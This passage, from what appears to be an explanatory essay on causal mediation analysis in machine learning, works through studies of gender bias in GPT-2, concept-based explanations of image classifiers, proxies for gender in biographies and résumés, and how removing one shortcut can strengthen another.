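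Patching the neurons one at a time is more informative. In GPT-2 small, their separate indirect effects sum to 4.0, while their joint effect is 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the corresponding figures are 2.9 and 225.2. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects differs from the joint effect by at most 11.3 percent in any of the GPT-2 models. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another, while heads work mostly independently.

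Part of the gap for neurons probably comes from measuring effects as ratios. Suppose 100 neurons each independently multiply the ratio by 1.046. Each has an effect of 0.046, so the separate effects sum to 4.6. Patching all 100 multiplies the ratio by 1.046¹⁰⁰, or about 90, for a joint effect of 89. Similarly, small effects that sum to 4.0 would compound to about 54, nearly half of the joint effect in GPT-2 small. For GPT-2 XL, a sum of 2.9 would compound to about 17. This calculation is rough because it ignores differences between prompts, but it suggests that compounding explains much of the gap in the small model and little of it in the largest.

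### What the total effect measures here

Consider a model with no stereotype about nurses, so that its ratio after "The nurse said that" is exactly 1. If it responds to "man" as GPT-2 does, its total effect is

13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1

A total effect of zero would be undesirable here, because a man is normally "he". It would require the model to treat "man" and "nurse" alike, which the network with random weights nearly does. So in this experiment, unlike in the test for counterfactual invariance, a total effect of zero does not indicate an unbiased model.

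The total effect that an unbiased model would have also varies between prompts. In Vig and colleagues' templates, "man" made "he" between 3.0 and 55.4 times as likely as "she", with an average of 21.9. For "woman", the reverse ratio averaged 17.2. An unbiased model with these responses would have an average total effect of about 21 for "man" and 16 for "woman". GPT-2 small's total effect of 112 is far above both, so the model does show a stereotype, but the starting ratio of 0.14 is the simplest measure of it.

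The total effect is the product of two numbers, since 13.1/0.14 = 13.1 × 7.1. The first is the response to "man", an explicitly male word, and the second is the preference for "she" after "nurse". On a logarithmic scale, the response to "man" contributes more than half of the total effect. This makes comparisons between models unreliable. XLNet, another language model in the study, has a total effect of only 0.73 on the professions, but its effect on Winobias is 0.33, larger than that of GPT-2 small. Its low score on the professions may mean that it has weak stereotypes or just that it responds weakly to "man" and "woman".

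The same problem affects the search for components. Patching a neuron from the man sentence into the nurse sentence transfers whatever that neuron encodes about the difference between the two words, including the fact that men are male. Some of the 4 percent of neurons may encode that fact and little about stereotypes of nurses. If so, deleting them could make the model worse at using "he" for a man without making it fairer to nurses.

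Winobias is a better test in this respect. A model that doesn't use stereotypes to decide whether the pronoun refers to the nurse or the farmer should give the same ratio for "she" and "he", so its total effect would be about zero. However, a model that ignores the pronoun would also score zero, so some of the effect's growth with model size may reflect better use of pronouns.

### Tying hidden units to a named concept

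Neurons do not come with labels such as "gender" or "age", even when their indirect effects are large. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey that describes interpretability research as causal mediation analysis, notes that studies of mechanisms often do not define the units they analyze. It recommends looking for new kinds of mediators that people can interpret and researchers can find without too much computation.

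In *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021) start from the concepts instead. They studied a chest X-ray classifier, a DenseNet-121 network with four main blocks of layers. Their data contained 473,000 images and 206,000 radiologists' reports. They took the concepts from the radiologists' wording, using a program that searched the reports for findings such as an enlarged outline of the heart and labelled each finding as present, absent or uncertain.

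For each concept, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the network's hidden units. They used lasso regression, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets most of them to zero. The units with nonzero weights become the mediator for that concept. But these units might only be correlated with the concept, and the network might not use them for its diagnosis.

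To test this, they trained a generator to alter an X-ray just enough to reverse the classifier's diagnosis. Let x be the original image and x′ the altered one. Let V be the units tied to the concept, R the other units in the same layer, and Φ the rest of the network after that layer. Then

IE = E[Φ(V(x′), R(x)) / Φ(V(x), R(x)) − 1]

DE = E[Φ(V(x), R(x′)) / Φ(V(x), R(x)) − 1]

This is the same patching as in GPT-2, but with a group of units instead of a neuron and two X-rays instead of two sentences.

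The average total effects were 0.97 for an enlarged heart, 0.89 for fluid around the lungs and 0.96 for fluid in the lungs. The researchers take these values as confirmation that the altered images reverse the diagnosis. The third block had the largest indirect effects for all the concepts. Randomly chosen units had low scores, so the units that the lasso selected do affect the diagnosis. The highest-ranked concepts also matched the signs that doctors associate with each disease.

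TCAV, which gave colour the highest possible concept score in a classifier that didn't use colour, selected the same ten concepts here in a slightly different order, so the causal step changed the ranking very little. This may be because the classifier does use the findings in the reports, in which case a correlation-based method would find them too.

The generator changes whatever reverses the diagnosis, so the indirect effect of "enlarged heart outline" is only the part of that change's effect that passes through units that predict an enlarged outline. Some units served several concepts, so part of the indirect effect may belong to another concept. The list of concepts also contains only what radiologists write down. They might mention a chest drain but have no reason to mention the tag a hospital prints on its images, so a classifier could rely on that tag without it appearing in the ranking.

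### Searching for components that act together

If neurons reinforce one another, ranking them one at a time can miss the groups that matter. Testing every group is impractical, since even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small can form about 770 trillion sets of ten.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, turn this into a problem that gradient descent can handle. Each component gets a dial m between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

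(1 − m) × its output in the current run + m × its output on the other sentence

With every dial at 0 or 1, this is ordinary patching. The search begins with all dials at 0.5 and minimises

1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁Σm + λ₂Σm(1 − m)

where ℓ is the joint indirect effect. The second term favours small groups and the third pushes each dial towards 0 or 1. The two weights λ₁ and λ₂ grow during the search, so that it can explore widely at first. For the heads of GPT-2 medium on Winogender, it took 1.6 minutes, while a greedy search took almost six hours and found groups with only slightly larger effects.

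On GPT-2 small, the joint search hardly improves on ranking heads individually. When a tenth of the heads are patched on Winobias, the individually strongest heads have an effect of 0.108 and the jointly chosen heads have an effect of 0.109, which fits the earlier finding that heads in GPT-2 work mostly independently. That finding doesn't carry over to every model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect is 0.279 for the individually strongest heads and 0.752 for the jointly chosen ones. On Winogender, however, the individually strongest tenth of Llama's heads had the larger effect, 0.450 against 0.366.

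The difference is very large for neurons. The next table shows the indirect effects in GPT-2 small on the profession prompts. The neurons here are the outputs of the network's feed-forward blocks, a different set from that in the 2020 study.

| Share of neurons patched | Individually strongest | Chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5% | 30.2 | 47.5 |
| Up to 5% | 84.7 | 146.4 |
| Up to 10% | 127.3 | 1,320.3 |
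| Up to 15% | 140.8 | 8,654.8 |

Replacing "nurse" with "man", and the other professions likewise, has an average total effect of 112 in the same model. Patching 15 percent of the neurons therefore has an effect 77 times as large as the total effect. This is possible because Yan and colleagues chose the group to maximise the effect, which leaves out the components that lower it, about half of those in every model they tested. If the nurse prompt's ratio of 0.14 rose by the average factor from patching, "he" would become about 1,200 times as likely as "she", compared with 13 times after "man". The effect of such a group is better evidence of how far an intervention could push the model than of how the word "nurse" normally influences the pronoun.

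It also makes "4 percent of the neurons match the full effect" harder to interpret. The effect doesn't level off once it reaches the total, so the percentage depends on how well someone searches for neurons.

The search also does not identify one definite set of heads. With a fifth of GPT-2 small's heads patched on Winobias, the greedy and joint searches reached nearly the same effect (0.116 and 0.115), but only 64 percent of the heads that appeared in either group appeared in both. The two methods therefore give different lists of the heads that carry the bias. Yan and colleagues add that gradient descent may miss the best group, that the settings need tuning, and that they worked mainly with small models and English text.

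### Mediation scores and repairs

Vig and colleagues hoped that mediation analysis would show where to intervene against bias, and researchers have since applied it to debiased models. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layers with the largest mediated effects are good places to repair a model.

The researchers asked several vision-language models whether a photograph contained, for example, a male nurse, naming the person's actual gender in one version of the question and the opposite gender in the other. The total effect is the change in the model's tendency to answer "yes" between the two versions. A perfectly accurate model should answer "yes" less often when the question names the wrong gender, so zero is again the wrong target for the total effect.

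To measure a layer's contribution, they run the question with the wrong gender and mix in activations from the question with the right one, usually at 40 percent. Replacing a language layer's whole output should restore the original answer at any depth, for the same reason that patching every neuron did in GPT-2, so differences between layers reflect how the rest of the network responds to a partial change. The gender in the question stays reversed throughout, so this is a version of the total indirect effect, and the direct effect is the rest of the total effect.

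In LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, the first language layer accounted for 33 percent of the total effect on one set of photographs, and the last for 65 percent. In InstructBLIP, another of the models, the layers' effects depended on the question. When the question mentioned an occupation, the last language layer had an effect of −0.27 and the last vision layer −0.03. When the question listed only skin tone and hair, the vision layers had the larger effects, at about −0.27.

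The results for vision layers may be unreliable. In these models, the vision encoder receives the photograph but not the question, so its activations should be identical in both runs, and swapping them should change nothing. One of the study's checks gives zero for LLaVA's vision layers, but the main results give about −0.04 for each layer.

Even the language layers raise a problem for the main argument for this view, because a component that matters in one setting may not matter as much in another. Tracing therefore describes only the inputs that someone tried, just as a behavioural test does. It can help researchers choose further inputs, but they still have to test them.

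For the repair, Zhao and colleagues scaled down some of the weights in one layer at a time and measured the change in a bias score. The table shows the results with the weights at 70 percent of their original size.

| Layer of LLaVA-1.5 | Mediated effect | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, first | −0.038 | +0.043 |
| Language, middle | −0.069 | +0.003 |
| Language, last | −0.076 | +0.182 |
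| Vision, first | −0.039 | +0.183 |
| Vision, middle | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Vision, last | −0.040 | +0.161 |

The middle language layer has the second-largest mediated effect, but weakening it changed almost nothing. Later layers may have offset the change (self-repair), but this experiment couldn't show that. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33 between mediated effects and the results of the repair. If we use the size of the mediated effect instead, the correlation across the table's six rows is about −0.18. With so few layers, neither correlation is good evidence for choosing a target by its mediation score.

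The larger changes may not be improvements. The researchers count a rise in the score as less bias, yet they define the score as the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, so a rise should mean more mistakes. They also warn that weakening the vision layers may simply have damaged the model's ability to process images, and they did not check whether it could still do its normal tasks.

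They advise treating mediation scores as a description of where replacing activations shifts the output most, not as instructions for repair. They "strongly caution" against removing the language layers with the largest scores, because those layers may also support tasks that people rely on, such as translation or describing images for blind users. Anyone who uses the scores to choose a repair target should first test the repair separately, on both the bias and the model's ordinary tasks.

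## Does the split depend on the list of concepts and on the edits?

The four views disagree about which effect matters. They also disagree, more fundamentally, about whether the split into direct and mediated effects describes the model or only reflects which concepts someone chose to list.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that decides whether the person in a photograph is young. If "young" is the only concept on the list, its whole effect on the prediction is direct. If we add gray hair and glasses, which both depend on age, part of the effect becomes mediated. A photograph contains only visible information, so in principle we could list every physical feature that changes with age, making the direct effect zero. The classifier and the total effect stay the same as the list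 changes. Bjøru and colleagues conclude that the direct effect is not a consistent measure.

Suppose ageing raises a classifier's "old" score by 0.15 through gray hair, 0.05 through glasses, and 0.60 through wrinkles and everything else, and that these effects do not interact.

| Listed concepts | Total | Direct | Mediated | Through gray hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | not measured |
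| Young, gray hair, glasses | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Young, every visible feature | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Defenders of the split can reply that it is meaningful when someone chooses the list for a stated purpose. For example, a shop that checks customers' ages by camera may want to know whether hair dye would fool the system. The shop should list gray hair, and the effect through gray hair is 0.15. Also listing glasses or wrinkles doesn't change this number, as long as hair color doesn't influence them. Only the direct effect changes, because it is the part of the effect that doesn't pass through any listed mediator.

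This is a good defence of measuring the effect through a particular concept, but a weaker one of the rule that a shortcut is gone when the direct effect is zero, because anyone could pass that test by listing more features. A tester would have to fix the list before measuring anything. Bjøru and colleagues also want the list to suit the people who will read the explanation, but they warn against including only the concepts that should guide the classifier, since this could hide the behaviour the tester is looking for.

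### Ageing faces and adding makeup

Bjøru and colleagues compared total and direct effects for two classifiers, one for age and one for attractiveness, but they did not test their argument by measuring one effect with several lists of concepts. Both classifiers were trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 labelled photographs of celebrities. An image generator edited the faces, and a causal model determined which other features should change as a result. For the direct effect, the researchers changed one concept and left the other listed concepts alone. The table shows the probability that a change would reverse the classifier's prediction.

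| Change | Total | Range the data allow | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One young woman becomes old | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0 |
| Young people classified as young become old | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Young women classified as unattractive put on makeup | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |

The classifier still labeled the woman in the first row as young when the generator aged her face but left her hair brown and added no glasses. It labeled the aged face as old when she had gray hair, glasses or both. The total effect of 0.121 is therefore the probability that she would have at least one of these features if she were old. It is low partly because gray hair is rare in CelebA, and in the causal model 77 percent of people would not have it whether they were young or old. If gray hair were certain in old age, her total effect would be 1. An estimate of the total effect therefore depends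 on the causal model, even though the total effect itself doesn't depend on the list of concepts.

For the whole group, letting hair and glasses follow age adds only 0.006. An aged face usually reverses the prediction by itself, which leaves little for gray hair to add. But adding gray hair to young faces reversed the prediction for 58 percent of men and 18 percent of women, although the poor quality of these images may have contributed. Combining these rates with how often hair turns gray in the causal model gives a natural indirect effect of about 0.05, roughly nine times the 0.006.

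The result for makeup depends on the arrows in the causal graph. Bjøru and colleagues let makeup influence whether a nose looks pointed and whether eyebrows look arched. They used a language model to help choose the direction of such arrows. If makeup and these features go together in the photographs for some other reason, those arrows should not be there, and the total effect is 0.353 instead of 0.410.

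### When every path runs through a named concept

A concept bottleneck model has a direct effect of zero by design. It first estimates how likely each named concept is to be present, such as "has a yellow belly" for a bird, and then predicts the species from these estimates alone, so the photograph can affect the prediction only through the named concepts.

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) build a more flexible version around an existing network. It represents each concept by a vector (a list of numbers). The vector's magnitude encodes whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode the form it takes, such as how sharp a left turn is. The output depends only on these vectors. Training penalises the network if changing an absent concept's vector affects the output, if the present concepts can't reproduce the correct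 output by themselves, or if their separate contributions don't add up.

The direct effect here is zero whatever the network has learned, so a zero isn't evidence that a shortcut is gone. Suppose a pneumonia classifier has vectors for fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, but none for the hospital's tag. If the fluid vector points in a slightly different direction for each hospital, the tag can still influence the diagnosis. A tester would see that influence as an effect mediated by "fluid", which sounds medically reasonable.

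Rountree and colleagues' measurements suggest that concept vectors carry extra information. One of their networks drives a car in a simulator, with the concepts "straight", "left" and "right". When left turns were compared with right turns, the "straight" vector accounted for 25 percent of the measured effect for left turns, although the car goes straight in neither. Each vector in this test contained only one number, but its sign may have been enough to distinguish the two turns.

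In their main result, from a flight simulator, 94.5 percent of the measured effect passed through concepts that were present, compared with 50.0 percent for an earlier design. But they measured each vector's effect while a different concept changed. If an aircraft stays in lead pursuit (aiming ahead of its target) and switches from climbing to diving, a vector that encoded only "lead pursuit" should contribute nothing. Yet for aircraft that were climbing in lead pursuit, this vector had the largest share, at 63 percent. Some of this may reflect other differences between the flights. Still, the 94.5 percent result doesn't show that each vector carries only its own concept, or how large the extra effects are.

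Standard bottleneck models have a similar problem. Rountree and colleagues trained one on bird photographs labelled with 112 attributes, and it predicted the attributes with 97.7 percent accuracy. They set each attribute to "absent" in turn and measured how much the species prediction changed. Attributes that were already absent accounted for 58 percent of the changes. A perfect model would already have given these attributes a probability of zero, so the edit would have changed nothing. Some of the changes may come from attributes that the model wrongly predicted as present, but small leftover probabilities can also carry information about something other than the attribute.

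The list matters here too, even though the direct effect is always zero. In separate runs on the flight task, removing one of the four concepts lowered the share that passed through present concepts from 97.3 percent to between 79.9 and 94.6 percent, depending on the concept. Making 10 percent of the labels wrong lowered it to 71.6 percent, while concept accuracy hardly changed. So a bottleneck can predict its concepts accurately without using them as their names suggest.

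### Letting concepts influence one another

In a standard bottleneck, every concept is a separate, direct cause of the prediction. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues object in *Causal Concept Graph Models* (2024) that this ignores how concepts depend on one another. Their example is an insurance premium based on smoking and other health conditions. Suppose the model adds 40 to the premium for smoking and 60 for lung disease. If a tester changes "smoker" to "non-smoker" for a smoker with lung disease, the lung disease remains and the premium falls by 40, which is the direct effect of smoking relative to lung disease.

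Dominici and colleagues instead let the model learn arrows between concepts. The network contains two copies of each concept, one as a possible cause and one as a possible effect. Trainable weights connect each cause to the other concepts, and training removes weak connections and penalises loops. If the model learns an arrow from smoking to lung disease, changing "smoker" can also remove the disease, and the premium falls by 100.

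These arrows describe how the model calculates its prediction, which may differ from how the world works. Dominici and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking. In that model, changing "smoker" doesn't change lung cancer, although a real person who had never smoked would be less likely to have it. We would also need a causal model of the world to know the total effect of smoking on a real applicant's prediction.

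In the general form of their design, each concept and the final label also receive an unnamed summary of the input. The input may therefore have a direct effect on the label that does not pass through the named concepts, whereas in a strict bottleneck this effect is zero.

### What the data can determine

Whether a tester can measure a split depends on where the mediators are. If they are inside a network, patching is enough to measure it, and Rountree and colleagues prove that hidden common causes can't distort such measurements in their design. Once a tester fixes the concept vectors, the output depends only on them and on any randomness in the final step, which is unrelated to how the network produced the vectors. The tester can still create combinations that never occur in practice, such as climbing and diving at once, so Rountree and colleagues swap the vectors of mutually exclusive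 concepts together.

Estimating natural effects for concepts in the world requires the same kind of untestable assumption as in the drug and aspirin example. No photograph shows a young face with the hair that the same person would have if old, so we must combine information from different people. The estimate would be wrong if, say, people who go gray early also have other features that make the classifier respond more strongly to gray hair.

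Without enough assumptions, the data may give only a range. Suppose that 1 percent of young people and 50 percent of comparable old people have gray hair. Among young people without gray hair, between 49.5 and 50.5 percent would have it if they were old. The lower figure applies if everyone who is gray when young would also be gray when old, and the upper figure if none of them would. But among young people with gray hair, the share who would have it if they were old could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

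This is why Bjøru and colleagues obtained narrow ranges but warn against relying on them in general. To get a single number, they assumed that nobody would have gray hair when young but not when old. They note that, for rare cases, two causal models that fit the data equally well can lead to opposite explanations, both with complete certainty.

The ranges are wider in the COMPAS study of risk scores for defendants. Rho and colleagues sampled many causal models that fit the data and reported the interval that contained 95 percent of the results. Being over 30 instead of under 30 directly changed the probability of a high score by between −23.5 and 0.1 percentage points. The indirect effect was between about −10 and 10 points, so it isn't clear whether it raised or lowered that probability.

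Both effects of race were exactly zero because of the causal graph, not because they were measured to be zero. Rho and colleagues inferred the graph from the data and background knowledge, and it contained no causal path from race to the score. They attributed the difference between groups to hidden common causes, with an estimated effect of 23 to 28 points. The graph with biased judges that they use to introduce the method would allow an indirect effect through prior convictions, so someone who prefers that graph has no reason to accept that the indirect effect is zero.

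### Errors in the edits

Even with a suitable list and the right causal graph, each edit has to change only what it is meant to change. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, edit photographs with a diffusion model, a generator that produces images by gradually removing noise. In their causal graph for faces, smiling makes people open their mouths. For someone who isn't smiling and whose mouth is closed, the three edits are:

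- Direct: add a smile but keep the mouth closed.
- Indirect: open the mouth as a smile would, but don't add the smile.
- Total: add a smile and open the mouth.

They subtract from each result a copy that the generator made without changing any concept, which reduces the effect of flaws in its reconstruction. As a further check, they expect the direct and indirect changes to add up to the total change. The changes don't add up if the features interact, for instance if a broad grin appears only when both features change. The changes to a classifier's predictions may not add up even when the changes to the pixels do.

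In early tests, the smile edits sometimes also removed people's hair or glasses. Rasal and colleagues attribute this to misleading correlations in the data. To reduce the problem, they gave the generator labels for gender, lipstick, baldness and hats, and kept these fixed during the edits. The list of concepts therefore affects the quality of the edits as well as the split.

They did not measure how such mistakes change an estimated effect, but a mistake can create a false effect. Suppose an age classifier ignores smiles but adds 0.30 to the "old" score if someone wears glasses. If the smile edit accidentally removes glasses from 10 percent of the faces, smiling appears to have a direct effect of −0.03 instead of zero.

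Incomplete edits cause a different error. Rasal and colleagues also removed skin markers from mammograms, because earlier classifiers had learned to associate the markers with cancer. They succeeded for 95 percent of triangular markers and 92 percent of circular ones. If a circular marker raises a classifier's cancer score by 0.20, a tester using these edits would measure an average effect of 0.184. This small underestimate might make a repaired classifier look slightly better than it is.

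A mistaken edit can also move an effect from the mediated part to the direct part. When Bjøru and colleagues aged the young woman's face without changing her hair, the prediction didn't change, so the direct effect was zero. If the generator had turned her hair gray by mistake, the classifier would have judged her old and the direct effect would have been 1. They consider this mistake plausible when a generator learns from the label "young" alone, and less likely when gray hair has its own label. However, they checked whether the edits separated age from gray hair only by looking at the images.

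Mistakes like these also affect estimates of the total effect, so in practice even the total effect can depend on the list of concepts. Age and gender are correlated in CelebA, and Bjøru and colleagues treat the correlation as an accident of how the photographs were collected. If gender were missing from the list, the generator might change a person's apparent gender while ageing the face, and a tester would then attribute part of gender's effect to age.

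Making the edits stronger doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one of Rasal and colleagues' comparisons, a setting that made the generator follow instructions more closely raised the accuracy score for smile edits from 92 to 95 out of 100. But it also raised the average error when the generator reproduced a face with no change requested, from 0.007 to 0.130. Rasal and colleagues also used separate classifiers to check whether changing smiles affected glasses, and vice versa. A tester can repeat this check for every labelled concept, but it won't detect changes in unlabelled features.

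## Does a removed shortcut come back through another concept?

Retraining a model without one concept can make it rely more on others, as happened with the repaired scorer. The views also differ on whether such a repair has worked.

The simplest case is a linear model with a concept c and a proxy p:

y = βc + γp + noise

Let δ be the slope of the best linear prediction of c from p in the training data. If we drop c and refit by least squares, the coefficient of p becomes

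γ′ = γ + βδ

The proxy takes over the part of the concept's contribution that it can predict. If the two are unrelated, δ is zero and the proxy's weight doesn't change. The repaired scorer follows this formula. The best additive approximation to the old scores has weights of 0.25 on gender and 0.15 on rugby, and the slope δ is 0.60, so rugby's new weight is 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30.

Suppose the concept causes its whole association with the proxy and changes the proxy by α. Its total effect is then β + αγ before the refit and αγ + αδβ after it. The share of the direct effect β that returns is therefore αδ, which equals the squared correlation between concept and proxy. For rugby, this share is 0.36.

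With several proxies, the share of the direct effect that returns is the R² from predicting the concept with all the proxies together. If 75 percent of men and 25 percent of women have a hobby, that hobby would restore 25 percent of the direct effect of gender. Ten such hobbies, related to one another only through gender, would restore 77 percent. Deleting a concept therefore achieves little when many weak proxies remain, as they usually do in text.

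### Biographies without names and pronouns

In the classic study of this problem, *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. They used three kinds of classifier: one based on which words appear, one based on averaged word embeddings, and a recurrent neural network. They then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained the classifiers again.

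They mainly measured the difference between the percentage of women and the percentage of men in an occupation whom the classifier identified correctly. With the gender words present, the word-based classifier correctly identified 71 percent of male surgeons and 54.5 percent of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6 percent of those it correctly identified.

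Deleting the gender words made these gaps smaller and left overall accuracy about the same, but some gaps remained very large. The gaps also still followed the gender imbalance across occupations. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the word-based classifier, from 0.86 to 0.71 for the embeddings, and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the neural network. These correlations don't measure the size of the gaps, since they would stay the same if every gap halved.

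The deleted words had a modest direct effect before the deletion. Swapping them for those of the other gender (and removing first names) changed between 4.6 and 12.2 percent of predictions, depending on the classifier. After the deletion this effect is necessarily zero, so all three classifiers would pass a test for direct effects of names and pronouns.

The biographies still contained proxies for gender. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, a new classifier predicted the person's gender from the remaining text with 65.5 to 68.2 percent accuracy. The most predictive words included "women", "husband" and "mother".

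There is weak evidence that the retrained classifiers relied more on these proxies. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the neural network paid more attention to "women" after the deletion, and somewhat more to "wife" and "husband", which fits the formula. But attention weights in a text add up to one, so deleting the pronouns leaves more attention for the other words. A word can also receive attention without changing the prediction much. Some of the remaining gap may have existed all along, for example because male and female surgeons describe different specialties.

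The network trained without pronouns gave much more attention to the word "she" in a test biography than the original network did. The researchers attribute this to the word embeddings, which let the network treat "she" like related words in its training data. Pronouns therefore also have to be removed from the text the model is given once it is in use.

### Recommendation letters and résumés

Recent work confirms that proxies are hard to remove. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American medical residency programme. They replaced names with placeholders and male terms with their female equivalents, so that all letters appeared to describe women. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to guess the applicant's gender, then masked the remaining words that most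 revealed gender and trained it again.

| Letters | Accuracy | Average recall for men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Names hidden | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| All gendered terms made female | 0.633 | 0.573 |
| Most revealing words also masked | 0.597 | 0.560 |

The accuracy figures are misleading because 69 percent of the letters were for men, so always answering "male" would be right more often than the last two models. Average recall is a fairer measure, with 0.5 as chance. By this measure, a little information about gender remains. The last step made so little difference that the change could be noise in a test set of about 900 letters. Llama 2, a larger model, had an average recall of exactly 0.5 after the masking, which suggests that it answered "male" every time.

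These results measure how well the text predicts gender, which corresponds to the R² above. They don't show whether a model that selects applicants would use that information, and Alexander and colleagues had no data on who was selected.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) measured the use of such cues directly in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They gave each of 2,484 anonymous résumés several identities while keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Male and female versions differed in a header (name, title and pronouns) and in descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". Five language models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and Mistral, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male version received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

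On 300 résumés, the researchers varied the header and the descriptions separately. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations. The header had a detectable effect in four of the eight, where it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, so hiding names and pronouns would leave a large part of the gap even in those four.

The models stayed the same throughout, so no rerouting occurred. The study measures an existing path that a retrained model might use more heavily. How the effect divides between the header and the descriptions also depends on the descriptions themselves, which Keita and colleagues wrote to fit stereotypes. A "technical lead" may sound better paid than a "people manager" for reasons other than gender.

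### Image shortcuts that take each other's place

In images, several unrelated shortcuts can predict the same label. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple shapes where colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. Two of their three types of network relied almost exclusively on colour, and did no better than chance on the other cues when the cues disagreed. When colour did not predict the label, the networks relied on size instead. With photographs of faces, the networks relied mainly on ethnicity, and on gender when ethnicity was not predictive.

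In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) asked whether repairs have the same result. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite images with a car in the centre, a background, and another object on the right. The classifier has to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, 95 percent of cars appear on a matching background, such as an alley for urban cars or a forest road for country cars, and 95 percent appear beside a matching object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Within each class, the background and the object are independent.

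With ordinary training, accuracy fell relative to images distributed like the training data by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 when only the object was, and by 69.2 when both were.

One repair, called SUBG, discards training images until a known shortcut is equally common in both classes. The table shows the gaps in percentage points before and after SUBG. The comparison models were chosen using the same labels.

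| Shortcut balanced | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | −14.6 to +1.3 | −11.3 to −36.4 | −68.5 to −35.8 |
| Object | −15.4 to −60.2 | −11.0 to +2.5 | −68.8 to −62.4 |

In both cases, the repair closed the gap it targeted but made the other one three to four times as large. Li and colleagues concluded that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others, and they found similar results for many other methods.

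Some of these methods infer the shortcut from the errors of a partly trained network, so the shortcut they find depends on how long that network has trained. After one pass through the data, the network relied mostly on the background; after two, it relied about equally on the background and the object. One such method, JTT, therefore widened the object gap to 13.3 points when it used the network from the first pass, but widened the background gap to 23.3 points when it used the network from the second.

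They also saw the pattern in ordinary photographs. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, have a Chinese watermark, and classifiers have learned to associate the two. Adding a watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points for a standard network and by 36 points for one trained not to rely on texture. But the test set has only 50 images per class, so the gap between the two networks is only three images.

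Their own method performed better. It trains separate final layers on images with swapped backgrounds, swapped objects or no changes, and combines these layers according to the type of image. This reduced the three gaps on UrbanCars to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. However, the method requires knowing both shortcuts in advance.

Later work gives some support to the idea that shortcuts compete. *MiMu* (2025) describes training classifiers with a background shortcut, a watermark shortcut or both. Accuracy without the shortcuts was lowest after training with the background alone, highest with the watermark alone, and in between with both. The paper interprets this as the watermark reducing reliance on the background. If so, removing the watermark could increase that reliance again.

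### How a gap can widen without any weight moving

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a different explanation for the UrbanCars results. Perhaps the classifier relies on the object exactly as much as before, but the background used to outweigh the object when the object suggested the wrong class.

The theory uses a linear classifier with a core feature, such as the car itself, and several shortcuts. Each has a strength s and votes for one of the two classes. "Covering" a shortcut means editing every training image so that the shortcut becomes random while the label stays correct. The margin on an image is

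margin = s(core) + strengths of uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label − strengths of uncovered shortcuts that disagree

and the classifier is right if the margin is positive. Covered shortcuts drop out of the sum.

Suppose the car has strength 1, the background 1.5 and the object 1.

| Misleading cues | No repair | Object covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
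| None | +3.5 | +2.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Background only | +0.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Object only | +1.5 | +2.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Both | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |

Before any repair, an image with only a misleading background has a margin of 1 − 1.5 + 1 = +0.5, because the car and the object together outweigh the background. Covering the object lowers the margin to −0.5, so the classifier gets the image wrong. It also raises the margin of the worst group, where both cues mislead, from −1.5 to −0.5.

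In general, covering a shortcut that agrees with the label makes a correct answer wrong exactly when the original margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's strength. Alavi proves that the worst group's accuracy can never fall as more shortcuts are covered, but accuracy in other groups still can. In this example, covering the object leaves the worst group wrong and makes a second group wrong too.

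In the logistic case, a feature's strength is the log-odds that it agrees with the label:

s = ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)]

where ρ is how often it agrees in training. A strength of 1.5 corresponds to agreement in about 82 percent of images. The features are independent within each class, so each one's strength depends only on its own ρ. Covering the object therefore doesn't change the weight on the background at all. It stays at 1.5, and the wider background gap comes entirely from the lost counterbalance.

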